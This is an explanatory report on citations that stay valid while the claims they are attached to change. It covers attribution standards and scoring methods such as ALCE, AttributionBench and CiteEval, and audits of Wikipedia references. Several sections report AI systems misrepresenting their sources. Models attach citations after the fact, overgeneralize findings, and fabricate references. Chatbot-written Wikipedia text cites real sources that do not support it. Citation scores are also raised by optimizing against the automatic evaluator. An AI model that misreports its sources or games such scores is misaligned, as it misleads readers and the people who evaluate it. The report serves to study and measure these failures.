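# Altered claims with valid citations: how often models, fact-checkers and readers accept them

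## What it means for a cited source to support a claim

A citation attaches a source to a statement so that a reader can check the statement. Encyclopedias, scientific papers and legal briefs have long relied on citations, and many AI systems now use them too. Retrieval-augmented language models, which fetch documents and write answers from them, usually include references. A citation fails when the source is real and on topic but the statement goes further than the source. Researchers have studied how often this happens, how often people and models notice, and whether a reference makes them less likely to notice.

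*Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a test case about Ebola's basic reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects where nobody is immune. In the source, a public-health passage, this number "typically sits around 1.5 to 2.0". A sentence citing the passage gives it as 2.0. The reference leads through a working link to a passage about Ebola that contains the right quantity and even the figure 2.0. The sentence still goes beyond its source, because it presents the top of a range as the value itself and drops the word "typically". The difference matters because, in the fifth round of transmission, one initial case leads to 32 new cases at a reproduction number of 2.0 and to about 8 at 1.5.

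### Support, truth and relevance

A claim is a statement in a text that can be true or false. A claim and the one source cited for it form a claim-citation pair. The source supports the claim if a careful reader would conclude from the source alone that the claim is true. Language model researchers also call this relation entailment.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) set out the standard behind this definition, named Attributable to Identified Sources. Suppose a system offers a set of passages *P* as the source for a statement *s*, read as of a time *t*. The statement is attributable to *P* if and only if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". The Ebola sentence fails this test, but "According to the passage, Ebola's reproduction number typically lies between about 1.5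 and 2.0" passes.

A source can support a claim it does not state if a reader can infer the claim from it. For example, a paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release of his album *Wonderwall Music* in November 1968 supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out. Whether a source supports a claim is less clear when the inference depends on background knowledge. The running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, add up to 558 minutes, but a reader has to know already that these films make up *The Lord of the Rings* before accepting 558 minutes as the length of the trilogy.

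Rashkin and colleagues told their human raters to mark an output as not fully attributable if it changed "only slight details" of its source or if any part of it was unsupported. This rule is easy to apply, but it gives a sentence with one wrong detail the same mark as a sentence with no basis. Other schemes therefore add a category for partial support, where the source backs some parts of a claim but not others. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from a published paper, a sentence that links high body-mass index to coronary heart disease, stroke, diabetes and cancer. The sentence cites a pooled analysis of heart disease and stroke that did not examine cancer.

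Obesity does raise the risk of several cancers, so that part of the sentence is true, but its citation does not support it. A source can also support a false claim. For example, a document that wrongly names Bonn as the capital of Germany supports the claim that Bonn is the capital. For this reason, Rashkin and colleagues left source quality to a separate evaluation, and Wang and colleagues told their annotators to ignore whether a claim might be true on other grounds.

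A source can be relevant to a claim without supporting it. Another example in the collection by Liu and colleagues is a sentence stating that 32% of HIV patients awaiting treatment were lost to follow-up. The cited source gives an average of 23%, which includes early deaths as well as patients lost to follow-up. A literature search on the subject could well return this source, and a checker who looked only at the topic would accept the citation.

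### Four ways a citation can fail

The simplest failure is a source that does not exist. Language models writing from memory can produce references in which every field looks right but the combination matches no publication. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) reports real-sounding venues paired with titles that no index lists, and author lists recombined from surnames common in the field. Searching for the title usually exposes these fabricated references.

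A citation can also point to a real but wrong source. Liu and colleagues found a sentence about organic materials in electronic devices that cites a study of mate choice in moths. A fault in the system that resolves article identifiers had led thousands of unrelated papers to cite the moth study. Wrong sources can far outnumber invented ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put legal questions to 15 models without internet access. Of the 5,140 legal citations in the answers, 45.2% named a real but wrong provision and 1.6% named a provision that does not exist. An AI judge that the team had validated against human experts graded the citations. Checking only that each provision exists would have caught about one in thirty of the bad citations.

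In the Ebola case, the citation points to the right source, but the claim has changed. An altered claim is one that has changed, by design or by accident, so that its citation is still valid but no longer supports it. An overstatement is an altered claim that is stronger, broader, more certain or more exact than its source. Looking up the reference does not reveal the change, so the checker has to read the source and compare it with the claim. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its taxonomy of legal errors, which has one category for cases that do not exist and another for real cases that do not support the proposition.

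The remaining failure leaves the claim fully supported. A model writes its answer without using the source and attaches a suitable citation afterwards.

### Correct and faithful citations

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the document also had a causal influence on the claim. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" and cite a document containing that fact. The output looks the same whether the model drew on the document or produced the answer from its training and then found a document that agreed. They call the second case post-rationalization. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, similarly distinguish whether a source could support a claim from whether it caused the claim.

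Wallat and colleagues state in their abstract that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The figure comes from an experiment with one model, Command-R+, which Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model used five passages to answer each question from NaturalQuestions, a collection of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. The researchers took a short phrase that carried a citation, such as "Carl Weathers" in an answer about the film *Rocky*, and appended it to another passage. They then ran the question again and counted how often the model cited the altered passage for that phrase, discarding trials in which the phrase did not reappear. When the altered passage was one that the model had rated relevant but had not cited, the model cited it in 273 of 476 trials (57%). When the passage came from an unrelated question, the model cited it in 116 of 936 trials (12%).

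The 57% is a share of trials with planted text, in the condition that gave the highest rate. It doesn't measure how often a user of Command-R+ would find that citations were added afterwards, or how often this happens in AI systems in general. Yet *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites the experiment for the statement that up to 57% of citations "in current attributed RAG [retrieval-augmented generation] systems" are post-rationalised. The reference is valid, but the claim is broader than the experiment supports, a mistake that the wording of the original abstract makes easy.

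Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a version of the planting test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found lower rates. Counting every trial, the model cited the doctored passage in 14.0% of trials on NaturalQuestions and in 2.9% on a set of questions about web text. They concede that the model may only have been following instructions, since the prompt told it to answer from the passages and the doctored passage did contain the planted words.

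Van Dort and Heuss found evidence that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct relies on shallow matching when it cites a document. They gave the model each short factual question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and swapped internal activations between the two runs to see which ones changed the decision to cite. That decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document.

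An unfaithful citation can still help a reader who wants to know whether a claim holds, because the source does support the claim. But it misleads a reader who takes it as a record of how the model reached the answer.

### How altered claims arise

Models tend to drop limits and qualifiers when they paraphrase. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared model-written and human-written summaries of the same 100 medical articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion, one that extends a result beyond the people studied, were 4.85 times as high in the model summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the ratio may not hold for current models.

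Human authors misstated their sources long before language models existed. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 uses of a source in medical writing. They estimated that 16.9% were wrong in some way and that 8.0% contained a major error, usually a claim the source does not support at all. One of the smaller errors was a reference to "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate has not improved since the 1980s. These figures include some second-hand references, where the cited paper only reports another paper's finding, so altered claims account for only part of them.

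Authors can also overstate a source by presenting its description as advice. A survey of 220 papers found that researchers had run from 1 to 96 focus groups per study, and it recommended no number. Liu and colleagues give the example of a later paper that cites the survey as recommending three. The survey team checked 205 articles that referred to its work and found this kind of misreading in 50.7%.

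An editor can make a citation misleading without changing the original claim. If a paragraph has one reference at its end and somebody inserts a new sentence just before it, the reference appears to cover the new sentence too. Wikipedia's advice page *Don't hijack references* warns editors against this and recommends moving the existing citation to before the new sentence.

A person can tamper with a claim by changing a single digit. Researchers alter claims on purpose to build tests, because they then know exactly which claims are wrong. Liu and colleagues had annotators write correct sentences about passages from research papers and then distort them in specified ways, such as by changing a number or stating a finding too broadly.

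### Two ways to misjudge a pair

A verifier, or AI judge, is a model that reads a claim and its source and decides whether the source supports the claim. Its false acceptance rate is the share of unsupported claims that it accepts as supported. Its false rejection rate is the share of supported claims that it rejects as unsupported. Human readers can make both kinds of error too. The counts below are invented for illustration.

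| | Source supports the claim | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier passes the claim | 747 | 51 |
| Verifier flags the claim | 83 | 119 |
| Total | 830 | 170 |

The false acceptance rate here is 51/170, or 30%, and the false rejection rate is 83/830, or 10%. Overall accuracy is 86.6%, but a verifier that passed every claim would score 83% with a false acceptance rate of 100%. The share of passed claims that are unsupported also depends on the mix of claims in the text. Of the 798 claims that this verifier passes, 6% are unsupported. If half the claims in a text were unsupported and both error rates stayed the same, 25% of the claims it passed would be unsupported.

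Liu and colleagues document one model wrongly accepting a claim and another wrongly rejecting one. In the first case, the source gave 1,593 annotations for a new dataset and 1,315 for an older one, and the citing sentence put the difference at 300. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, correctly computed the difference as 278 but accepted the sentence as "a reasonable approximation". In the second, GPT-6.1-sol from OpenAI flagged a sentence because the source did not explicitly mention "user questions". The annotators had accepted the sentence because the source described training data for a program that classifies what users want. Three of the eight models tested agreed with the annotators. Both error rates therefore depend on how strictly the annotators read the sources.

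### Prevalence, detection and causation

Estimating how common unsupported claims are requires a representative sample of claim-citation pairs from ordinary texts. Baethge and Jergas provide such an estimate for medicine. Test collections can't be used for this because their makers choose the proportion of errors. For example, about 65% of the 1,453 citations in the dataset by Liu and colleagues are wrong because of how they built it, so the figure doesn't show how often scientists misquote. Wang and colleagues say that their test cases can't be used to estimate prevalence.

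Detection rates measure how many of the unsupported claims a verifier or reader catches. Planted errors make this easier to measure, because researchers know in advance which claims are unsupported.

When a person or model accepts an altered claim that has a citation, the citation isn't necessarily the cause. A reader who accepts "Ebola's reproduction number is 2.0" may have trusted the reference, may have skimmed the passage and seen the figure 2.0, or may have been ready to believe the sentence with no reference at all. To measure the citation's effect, a study has to test the same claims with and without it. If readers accept 60% of altered claims with a citation and 57% of the same claims without one, the citation accounts for three percentage points.

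Khan and Bhuyan show how much a raw rate can mislead without a comparison. In one variant of their test, they planted a phrase in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence, then checked whether the new answer cited that passage anywhere. The model cited the passage in 100% of trials without the planted phrase and in 79% to 90% of trials with it, depending on the dataset. Without the first figure, the second would look like strong evidence that the phrase attracts citations.

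## How citation support is scored automatically

Comparing how well AI systems cite sources takes thousands of judgments about whether a source supports a claim, so researchers often use an automated verifier and combine its results into a score. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, an early benchmark of this kind. Researchers still use its two citation scores, and *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adapts them to documents that contain more than text.

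### From passages to a score

In ALCE, a system receives a question and a large collection of 100-word passages. It writes an answer in which each sentence may cite up to three passages. The verifier is an entailment model, which tests whether one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). For each sentence *s*, ALCE joins the cited passages *C* into one premise and uses *s* as the hypothesis. The output φ(*C*, *s*) is 1 if the passages entail the sentence and 0 if they do not.

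Citation recall is the share of sentences that have full support. A sentence without citations counts as 0.

> citation recall = (sentences with φ(*C*, *s*) = 1) ÷ (all sentences)

Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to this support. A citation *c* is irrelevant if it cannot support the sentence alone and the other cited passages can support it without *c*:

> *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1

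> citation precision = (citations that are not irrelevant, in sentences with φ(*C*, *s*) = 1) ÷ (all citations)

This rule does not penalize a redundant citation if it supports the sentence by itself. Gao and colleagues chose it because human writers often cite several sources for an important claim.

An invented answer shows how the scores work. Passage A reports that the Continental Congress voted for independence on 2 July 1776. Passage B reads "On 3 September 1783 British and American negotiators signed the Treaty of Paris, in which Britain recognised American independence." Passage C gives the population of the American colonies. The answer has three sentences:

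1. The Continental Congress voted for independence on 2 July 1776. (Cites A and C.)
2. Britain recognised American independence in the Treaty of Paris, signed on 3 September 1783. (Cites B.)
3. The Treaty of Paris came about seven years after Congress voted for independence. (Cites A and B.)

Suppose the entailment model makes no mistakes. All three sentences are fully supported, so citation recall is 3/3. Of the five citations, only the one to C is irrelevant, because A supports sentence 1 without it. Both citations for sentence 3 count because A and B each give only one of its two dates. Citation precision is therefore 4/5.

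Now change 1783 to 1785 in sentence 2. Passage B no longer supports the sentence, so both scores should fall.

| Check | Original answer | Altered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with a citation | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Working links | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Words of sentence 2 that occur in passage B | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Citation recall | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Citation precision | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Counting citations and testing links give the same results after a claim is altered, because the references have not changed. Word overlap drops by one word in fourteen, whereas a faithful paraphrase with two synonyms would lose two. Searching the passage for each number in the sentence would catch 1785, but it would pass the Ebola sentence because its source contains the figure 2.0. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) summarises tests of real output from deep research agents, which search the web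 in many steps and write long reports. Most of their links worked and led to relevant pages, but the reports' claims matched those pages much less often.

How far precision drops depends on which sentence contains the altered number. Changing "seven" to "nine" in sentence 3 instead would also lower recall to 0.67, but precision would fall to 0.40 because that sentence has two citations. ALCE compares each sentence only with the passages it cites, so neither score is affected when the answer that dates the treaty to 1785 contradicts its own third sentence.

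### How far to trust the score

Entailment models make mistakes. When Gao and colleagues had people judge a sample of answers, ALCE's verdicts matched the human judgments 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. The model flagged 82.3% of the sentences that people considered insufficiently supported and accepted the other 17.7%.

Precision agreed less well with human judgments partly because the entailment model has no category for partial support. Suppose one passage supports half of a sentence and two others together support all of it. ALCE labels the first passage irrelevant, although it would help a reader. People agreed with only 66.1% of ALCE's "irrelevant" labels. The definition used can change precision a great deal. In *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo has a precision of 39.5 under ALCE's definition and 72.3 under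 a revised one, while its recall hardly differs, at 23.7 and 26.1.

A system can also raise its score faster than it improves its citations. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On one set of questions, automatic recall rose from 75.3 to 83.9, while human-judged recall rose only from 74.7 to 79.3. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) reports a larger gap from the 2025 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation campaign. Filtering citations raised automatic citation support from 0.83 to 0.99 in one task, but the filter worked much like the automatic evaluation. In another task, where people judged the citations, precision ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 across methods.

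### Testing the verifiers

In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested a range of verifiers on the same data. They collected claims, evidence and human labels from seven earlier datasets, reduced the different labelling schemes to "attributable" and "not attributable", and balanced the two labels. Four datasets supplied 13,322 training pairs and 1,610 test pairs. The other three supplied 1,686 test pairs unlike the training data. The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. F1 combines how many of a label's cases the verifier finds with how often it is right when it gives that label.

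After fine-tuning on the training pairs, GPT-3.5 scored 77.7% on the four familiar datasets and 81.9% on the other three. GPT-4, reasoning step by step without fine-tuning, scored 73.3% and 78.9% respectively.

These averages don't show the trade-off between false acceptances and false rejections. On a dataset of answers from AI search engines, fine-tuning raised GPT-3.5's macro-F1 from 62.0% to 82.0%. Half of the pairs in this dataset are unsupported, so the published error counts imply that its false acceptance rate fell from 61% to 13%. Its false rejection rate rose from 8% to 23%. Stricter prompts also reduced false acceptances but increased false rejections, with little overall gain.

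Li and colleagues then examined 321 errors that GPT-3.5 made when it reasoned step by step. In 66% of them, the model had missed a fine detail or failed to draw a needed inference. One claim was that a man had been an important Party member "but became a traitor". The evidence described a Party leader who "fell out of favor with the regime", and the model treated the two as equivalent.

Another 26.8% of the errors arose because the annotators had seen whole web pages, while the model received only the extracts they had copied. A label that was right for the whole page could therefore be wrong for the extract.

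It isn't always clear which errors belong in this group. One claim stated that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. According to the extract, by 2026 it will have been 24 years since Ireland last played in the finals. The annotators accepted the claim and GPT-3.5 rejected it. Li and colleagues argue that the label is wrong because the extract alone cannot support the claim. But 24 years before 2026 is 2002, so a reader who knows that "the finals" means the World Cup could accept the claim based on the extract.

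### Scores in 2026

Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, ran eight automatic scorers on the four main AttributionBench test sets and on VitaminC, a fact-checking collection of short, edited claims. They measured AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a random supported pair above a random unsupported one, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives three of the eight scorers. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in wording and meaning, and MiniCheck is a small model built for checking claims against documents.

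| Test set | Entailment model | BERTScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch (AI search answers) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA (specialist questions) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| VitaminC (edited claims) | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

None of the eight scorers did well on every dataset. The entailment model was the best on AttributedQA but close to chance on LFQA. BERTScore was the best on LFQA but only a little above chance on VitaminC, where many unsupported claims closely resemble their evidence. Good performance on generated answers is therefore weak evidence that a scorer will detect an altered number. However, VitaminC is only one dataset, and its claims differ from generated answers in other ways.

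Large language models perform more consistently than the automatic scorers. Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic, scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four AttributionBench sets, but it cost about 100 times as much and gave no usable score for 15% of the pairs. Ding and colleagues also had Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 label 160 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.83 between the two models but only about 0.47 between the models and the human labels. The models' accuracy was 93% and 88% on AttributedQA, but 58% and 63% on ExpertQA.

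With 40 pairs per dataset, these percentages are rough. But fine-tuned GPT-3.5 had already reached a macro-F1 of 61% on ExpertQA in 2024, and models have improved a lot since then. The lack of progress suggests that the labels or the extracts limit the score on ExpertQA more than the models do. According to *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Seo and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers on 14 benchmarks and found that ambiguous labels substantially affected the rankings.

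### Ratings instead of yes or no

In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) object to the entailment label itself. An entailment model checks a sentence against only the passages it cites. If an answer about inertia cites a science-fiction film script that happens to explain the idea correctly, the citation gets full credit, even if the system had also retrieved a physics book. A citation that supports only part of a sentence can get no credit, even if no better source is available. ALCE also counts uncited sentences as failures when they don't need a citation, such as those that repeat the user's question or do arithmetic on figures from earlier sentences.

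Xu and colleagues collected 1,200 answers from four models and showed annotators all the passages that each model had received. The annotators first decided where each sentence came from. For the 87% of sentences that drew on the passages, they then edited the citations. They could delete citations that were misleading, redundant or worse than an available alternative, and add citations that supplied missing evidence, replaced a weaker source or increased credibility. Finally, they rated the original citations from 1 to 5. Three annotators worked on each answer independently, and Xu and colleagues averaged their ratings.

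The automatic version, CiteEval-Auto, has GPT-4o follow the same steps. It combines two ratings, one that GPT-4o gives directly after listing its edits and another that comes from a formula:

> rating = *b* + the sum, over all types of edit, of *d* × (edits of that type ÷ all edits)

The team used human ratings to fit the constant *b* and a weight *d* for each type of edit, counting a decision to keep a citation as an edit. Additions lowered the rating more than deletions did, so missing evidence was penalized more than surplus citations.

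For individual sentences, CiteEval-Auto's ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings, compared with 0.41 for ALCE-style recall. Part of this gain comes from the stronger model, since an entailment-based recall score that also used GPT-4o reached 0.61. When only sentences with citations are counted, CiteEval-Auto's correlation falls to 0.47, hardly better than the 0.46 of AttrScore, an older method that sorts each citation into one of three categories. This lower figure is more relevant to altered claims, which by definition have citations.

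The same rating can also reflect different faults. Under the guidelines, a 3 can mean that a sentence lacks some of its evidence or that it has several unnecessary citations. The edits are more informative because annotators can add a citation numbered 0 for a fact that none of the passages supports. In the altered answer above, that citation would mark 1785 as unsupported.

### Claims with several parts or several sources

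Many sentences state more than one fact. Xu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that explains both a network hub and a network switch but cites a passage that covers only the hub. A yes/no label has to mark the whole sentence as unsupported.

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, used three labels instead, worth 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Weighted recall is the sum of these values divided by the number of sentences. To save money, the judges read only the first passage each sentence cited.

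In the invented answer, this method gives the altered sentence about the treaty 0.5, because everything except the year is right. Sentence 3 is correct but needs two sources, and it would probably also get 0.5, because passage A gives only the date of the vote. Changing the year lowers weighted recall from 0.83 to 0.67, half the drop in ALCE's recall.

Judges also disagree most about partial support. Human judges and GPT-4o gave the same label to 56% of the 6,742 pairs that the humans assessed without seeing the model's label. The humans found no support in 2,338 pairs and GPT-4o in only 1,211, often because GPT-4o chose partial support instead. Another person who reassessed a sample of the disagreements agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original judge about a third of the time, so the human labels are not a reliable standard here either. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval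 Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the next year's campaign set longer questions that require material from several documents.

Another approach is to split each sentence into separate facts. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) checks every fact against all the citations in its sentence, because models seldom show which citation belongs to which fact. Gemini 2.5 Flash grouped its citations at the end in 47 of the 58 cases where it gave more than one. Splitting shows which part of a sentence fails, but averaging the results can hide the failure. A sentence with ten facts, one of which has an altered number, would still score 0.9.

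Some facts need several sources to support them, and according to *Attributable by Construction* (2026), such facts are common in summaries of several documents. A verifier that reads one passage at a time cannot recognise this joint support. It can if the passages are joined, as in ALCE, but Thakur and colleagues had the impression that GPT-4o judged better with one passage at a time.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, tested both difficulties with CAQA, a benchmark of 161,174 examples. They took the facts needed to answer each question from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. They deleted some of these facts to create partial support, and replaced the answer with another name to create a contradiction. ChatGPT then turned the facts into prose citations.

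Without examples in its prompt, GPT-4 scored 0.69 when one citation was enough and 0.45 when it had to link facts across several. Its F1 for partial support was 0.46, the best of any model without fine-tuning, and rose to 0.52 with examples. Models often accepted evidence that only shared keywords with the answer. Fine-tuning raised most scores above 0.90, but much of the improvement was specific to CAQA. Vicuna-13B, an open model, scored 0.93 on CAQA after fine-tuning but 0.38 on 215 hand-labelled examples from ALCE.

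## Wikipedia: real references under sentences they do not support

Wikipedia asks editors to support claims with published sources, but they can publish text before anyone checks it against those sources. A 2025 audit found articles in which almost none of the references supported the sentences they were attached to.

### The Wiki Education audit

Wiki Education trains students and other newcomers to edit Wikipedia, and its programs supply about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors. Its January 2026 blog post, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, describes what staff found when participants began to use chatbots. Staff ran all 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which flagged 178 of them. About half the staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 comparing the flagged articles with their sources.

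Only 7% of the flagged articles, about 12, had invented references, though the staff had expected to find them. Checking only that each source exists would have found nothing wrong with the other 93%. More than two thirds of the flagged articles failed verification because they had plausible sentences citing real, relevant-looking sources that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

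The published results don't separate claims that a chatbot altered from claims that it wrote from memory and then paired with a source. Some claims may also have cited the wrong source. The Taiwanese news report *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes such a case from WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who look for chatbot text. An AI-written passage in the article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited real German and French sources that were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism.

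Wiki Education's staff reviewed only the articles that Pangram had flagged, and they knew these had been flagged. They didn't check a sample of the other 2,900, so the audit gives no failure rate for articles that people wrote themselves and can't show how much of the problem came from chatbots. The post also doesn't give the number of sentences that had to fail before an article counted as failing.

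The detector, Pangram, seems to have produced few false positives. It flagged no article from before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. When a research team tested it on student edits from 2015 up to that launch, it classed all of them as human-written. This is evidence that the flagged articles contained AI text, but not that unflagged articles had better references.

From the autumn of 2025, Wiki Education checked participants' edits almost as they made them and emailed those whose text Pangram flagged. That term, 5% of participants had flagged text in live articles, compared with the 25% it had expected from the earlier trend. Its July follow-up, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), reports that the flagged share of student contributions peaked in spring 2025 and then fell to just above 10%. Most of these flags concern drafts and exercises, so this figure is not comparable with the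 5% for live articles. Wiki Education also cannot reliably measure how much AI text Pangram misses, and some of the fall could come from students disguising chatbot text better.

In March 2026 the English Wikipedia community banned editors from adding text written by chatbots, except for AI-assisted translation and minor copyediting. Wiki Education discourages both of these uses. It doesn't treat a flag as proof of AI use, but its staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the participant to quote the source paragraph behind each claim. If the participant can do so, the text may return.

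### How often ordinary references fall short

*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline from nearly 100,000 claims in the main text of 1,485 English Wikipedia articles about people. Each claim comes from a sentence that cites a publicly accessible web page.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, split each sentence into single-fact claims. For example, a sentence about Joe Biden's move to Delaware in 1953 yields the claims "Biden moved in 1953" and "Biden moved to Delaware". For each claim, the model chose up to three sentences from the cited source that together gave the strongest evidence for or against it, then scored the claim from −1 (refuted) to 1 (fully supported). Walden and colleagues counted scores of 0 or below as unsupported. By this measure, 29.5% of the claims were unsupported, 35.7% were partially supported and about 35% were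 fully supported.

The scores are fairly noisy. Three of the researchers scored 160 claims by hand, and the model's agreement with them averaged 0.66 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), the researchers' agreement with one another was only 0.54, and the unsupported share was 26.5%. The rate is therefore better read as roughly 30% than as a precise figure.

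The rate also doesn't measure how many claims are false. Some of the unsupported claims give background that the source had no reason to mention, such as that Yorktown was the last campaign of the Revolutionary War. Others result from splitting sentences, such as "There was a cabinet." One claim was that some accounts report that George Washington opposed flogging. The source contained such an account but also others that contradicted it, and such conflicting evidence can lower a score to 0 or below.

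Many of the articles rely on books and paywalled publications, which Walden and colleagues could not check at this scale. If a sentence cites both a website and a book, but only the book contains the fact, the claim could count as unsupported. Wikipedia editors also often put one reference at the start or end of a paragraph to cover several sentences, so the right source may be attached to a neighbouring sentence.

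The study may also overstate how well references support the sentences that cite them. Walden and colleagues chose biographies because facts such as birth dates and schooling are seldom controversial, and they expect weaker support in articles on subjects such as theories or religions. They also left out sentences with no citation, and they suspect the supported share would be lower if they had counted every sentence that needs one.

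Contradictions within Wikipedia are closer to a measure of error, because two contradictory statements can't both be true. *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2025) estimates that at least 3.3% of the facts on English Wikipedia are inconsistent with others there. That figure leaves out false statements that nothing else on Wikipedia contradicts, but it is far below 30%.

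The 30% baseline is a share of claims and Wiki Education's two thirds is a share of articles, so they can't be compared directly. If an article has ten cited claims, each with an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, the chance that at least one is unsupported is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Nearly every ordinary article would therefore fail if one unsupported claim were enough. Wiki Education's finding that nearly every cited sentence failed in most of the flagged articles is more informative, because that rate is far above 30% even allowing for the different methods.

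### Edits under an untouched reference

A reference can also stop supporting a sentence when someone later edits the sentence. Anyone can change 1783 to 1785 in a Wikipedia article and leave the footnote as it was. An honest editor can cause the same fault by updating a population figure from a new census but still citing the old one. The article's history records the change, but a reader of the current page sees only a sentence with a working reference. Researchers have used factual revisions from these histories to build test data for automated fact-checkers.

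An opinion piece in The Signpost (2013), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, classified false content by how easily it could fool the editors checking it. It listed falsehoods without a reference separately from those inserted under a legitimate one. Most of what researchers know about how long errors last concerns the unreferenced kind.

In *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008), the philosopher P. D. Magnus tested how quickly editors correct small falsehoods. In November and December 2007, Magnus inserted invented statements into articles, nearly all of them about philosophers. These included claims that Bertrand Russell had published a volume of poetry under the name Christian Bellows and that David Hume wrestled with local sportsmen in Bristol. The raw data, in Magnus's *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, list 36 of these statements. Within about two days, editors had removed 15 and flagged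 3 as doubtful or unsourced, while the other 18 remained.

The 15 removals took between two minutes and 21 hours. After that, editors caught only one more statement, which they flagged but did not remove. Several removals also depended on each other. One editor undid three of the changes within minutes, and another editor undid three others. An editor who spots one bad change can look up the same contributor's other edits, so a lone falsehood is harder to catch than one of a series.

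None of the 36 statements had a reference, which gave editors a reason to object. The editor who removed a sentence about Michel Foucault's paintings sent a scripted warning against "adding content without citing a reliable source". Another marked the Hume sentence "citation needed", though too late for Magnus to count it. An altered claim already has a reference, so editors have no missing citation to notice. It may last longer than Magnus's statements did, but the experiment included no false statements with references for comparison.

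Magnus (2023), in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, repeated the study and found "surprisingly similar results", even though both Wikipedia and its community had changed. Wikipedia did much better in an earlier test by another professor, Alexander Halavais. He planted errors, including a claim that *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for editing, and volunteers removed them all within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006). The gap between these results suggests that the catch rate depends heavily on which articles a tester picks and who is watching them.

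Retracted papers are a closer parallel to altered claims, although here the source's status changes while the sentence citing it stays the same, so no change on the page prompts editors to recheck it. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* reports an analysis of 1,181 Wikipedia citations to such papers. Editors had added just over half of them before the retraction. Many of these were corrected quickly, but the median time to correction was 3.68 years.

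The task *Identify cases where reference does not support published claim*, on the Wikimedia Foundation's public tracker, Phabricator, proposes a bot to check sentences on Wikipedia, which the foundation runs. The bot would compare each sentence with its sources, mark any that failed, and store a checksum, a short code computed from the sentence's text. If somebody later changed a digit, the checksum would almost certainly no longer match, and the bot would check the sentence again. It would still have to determine whether the source supports the new version, because a mismatch shows only that the wording has changed.

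### Side, an earlier system

Many of Wikipedia's automated aids look for missing references. The *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026), for example, finds sentences that need a citation. *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2022) deals with existing references. It describes a system called Side, which looks for citations that probably don't support their claims and suggests replacements from the web.

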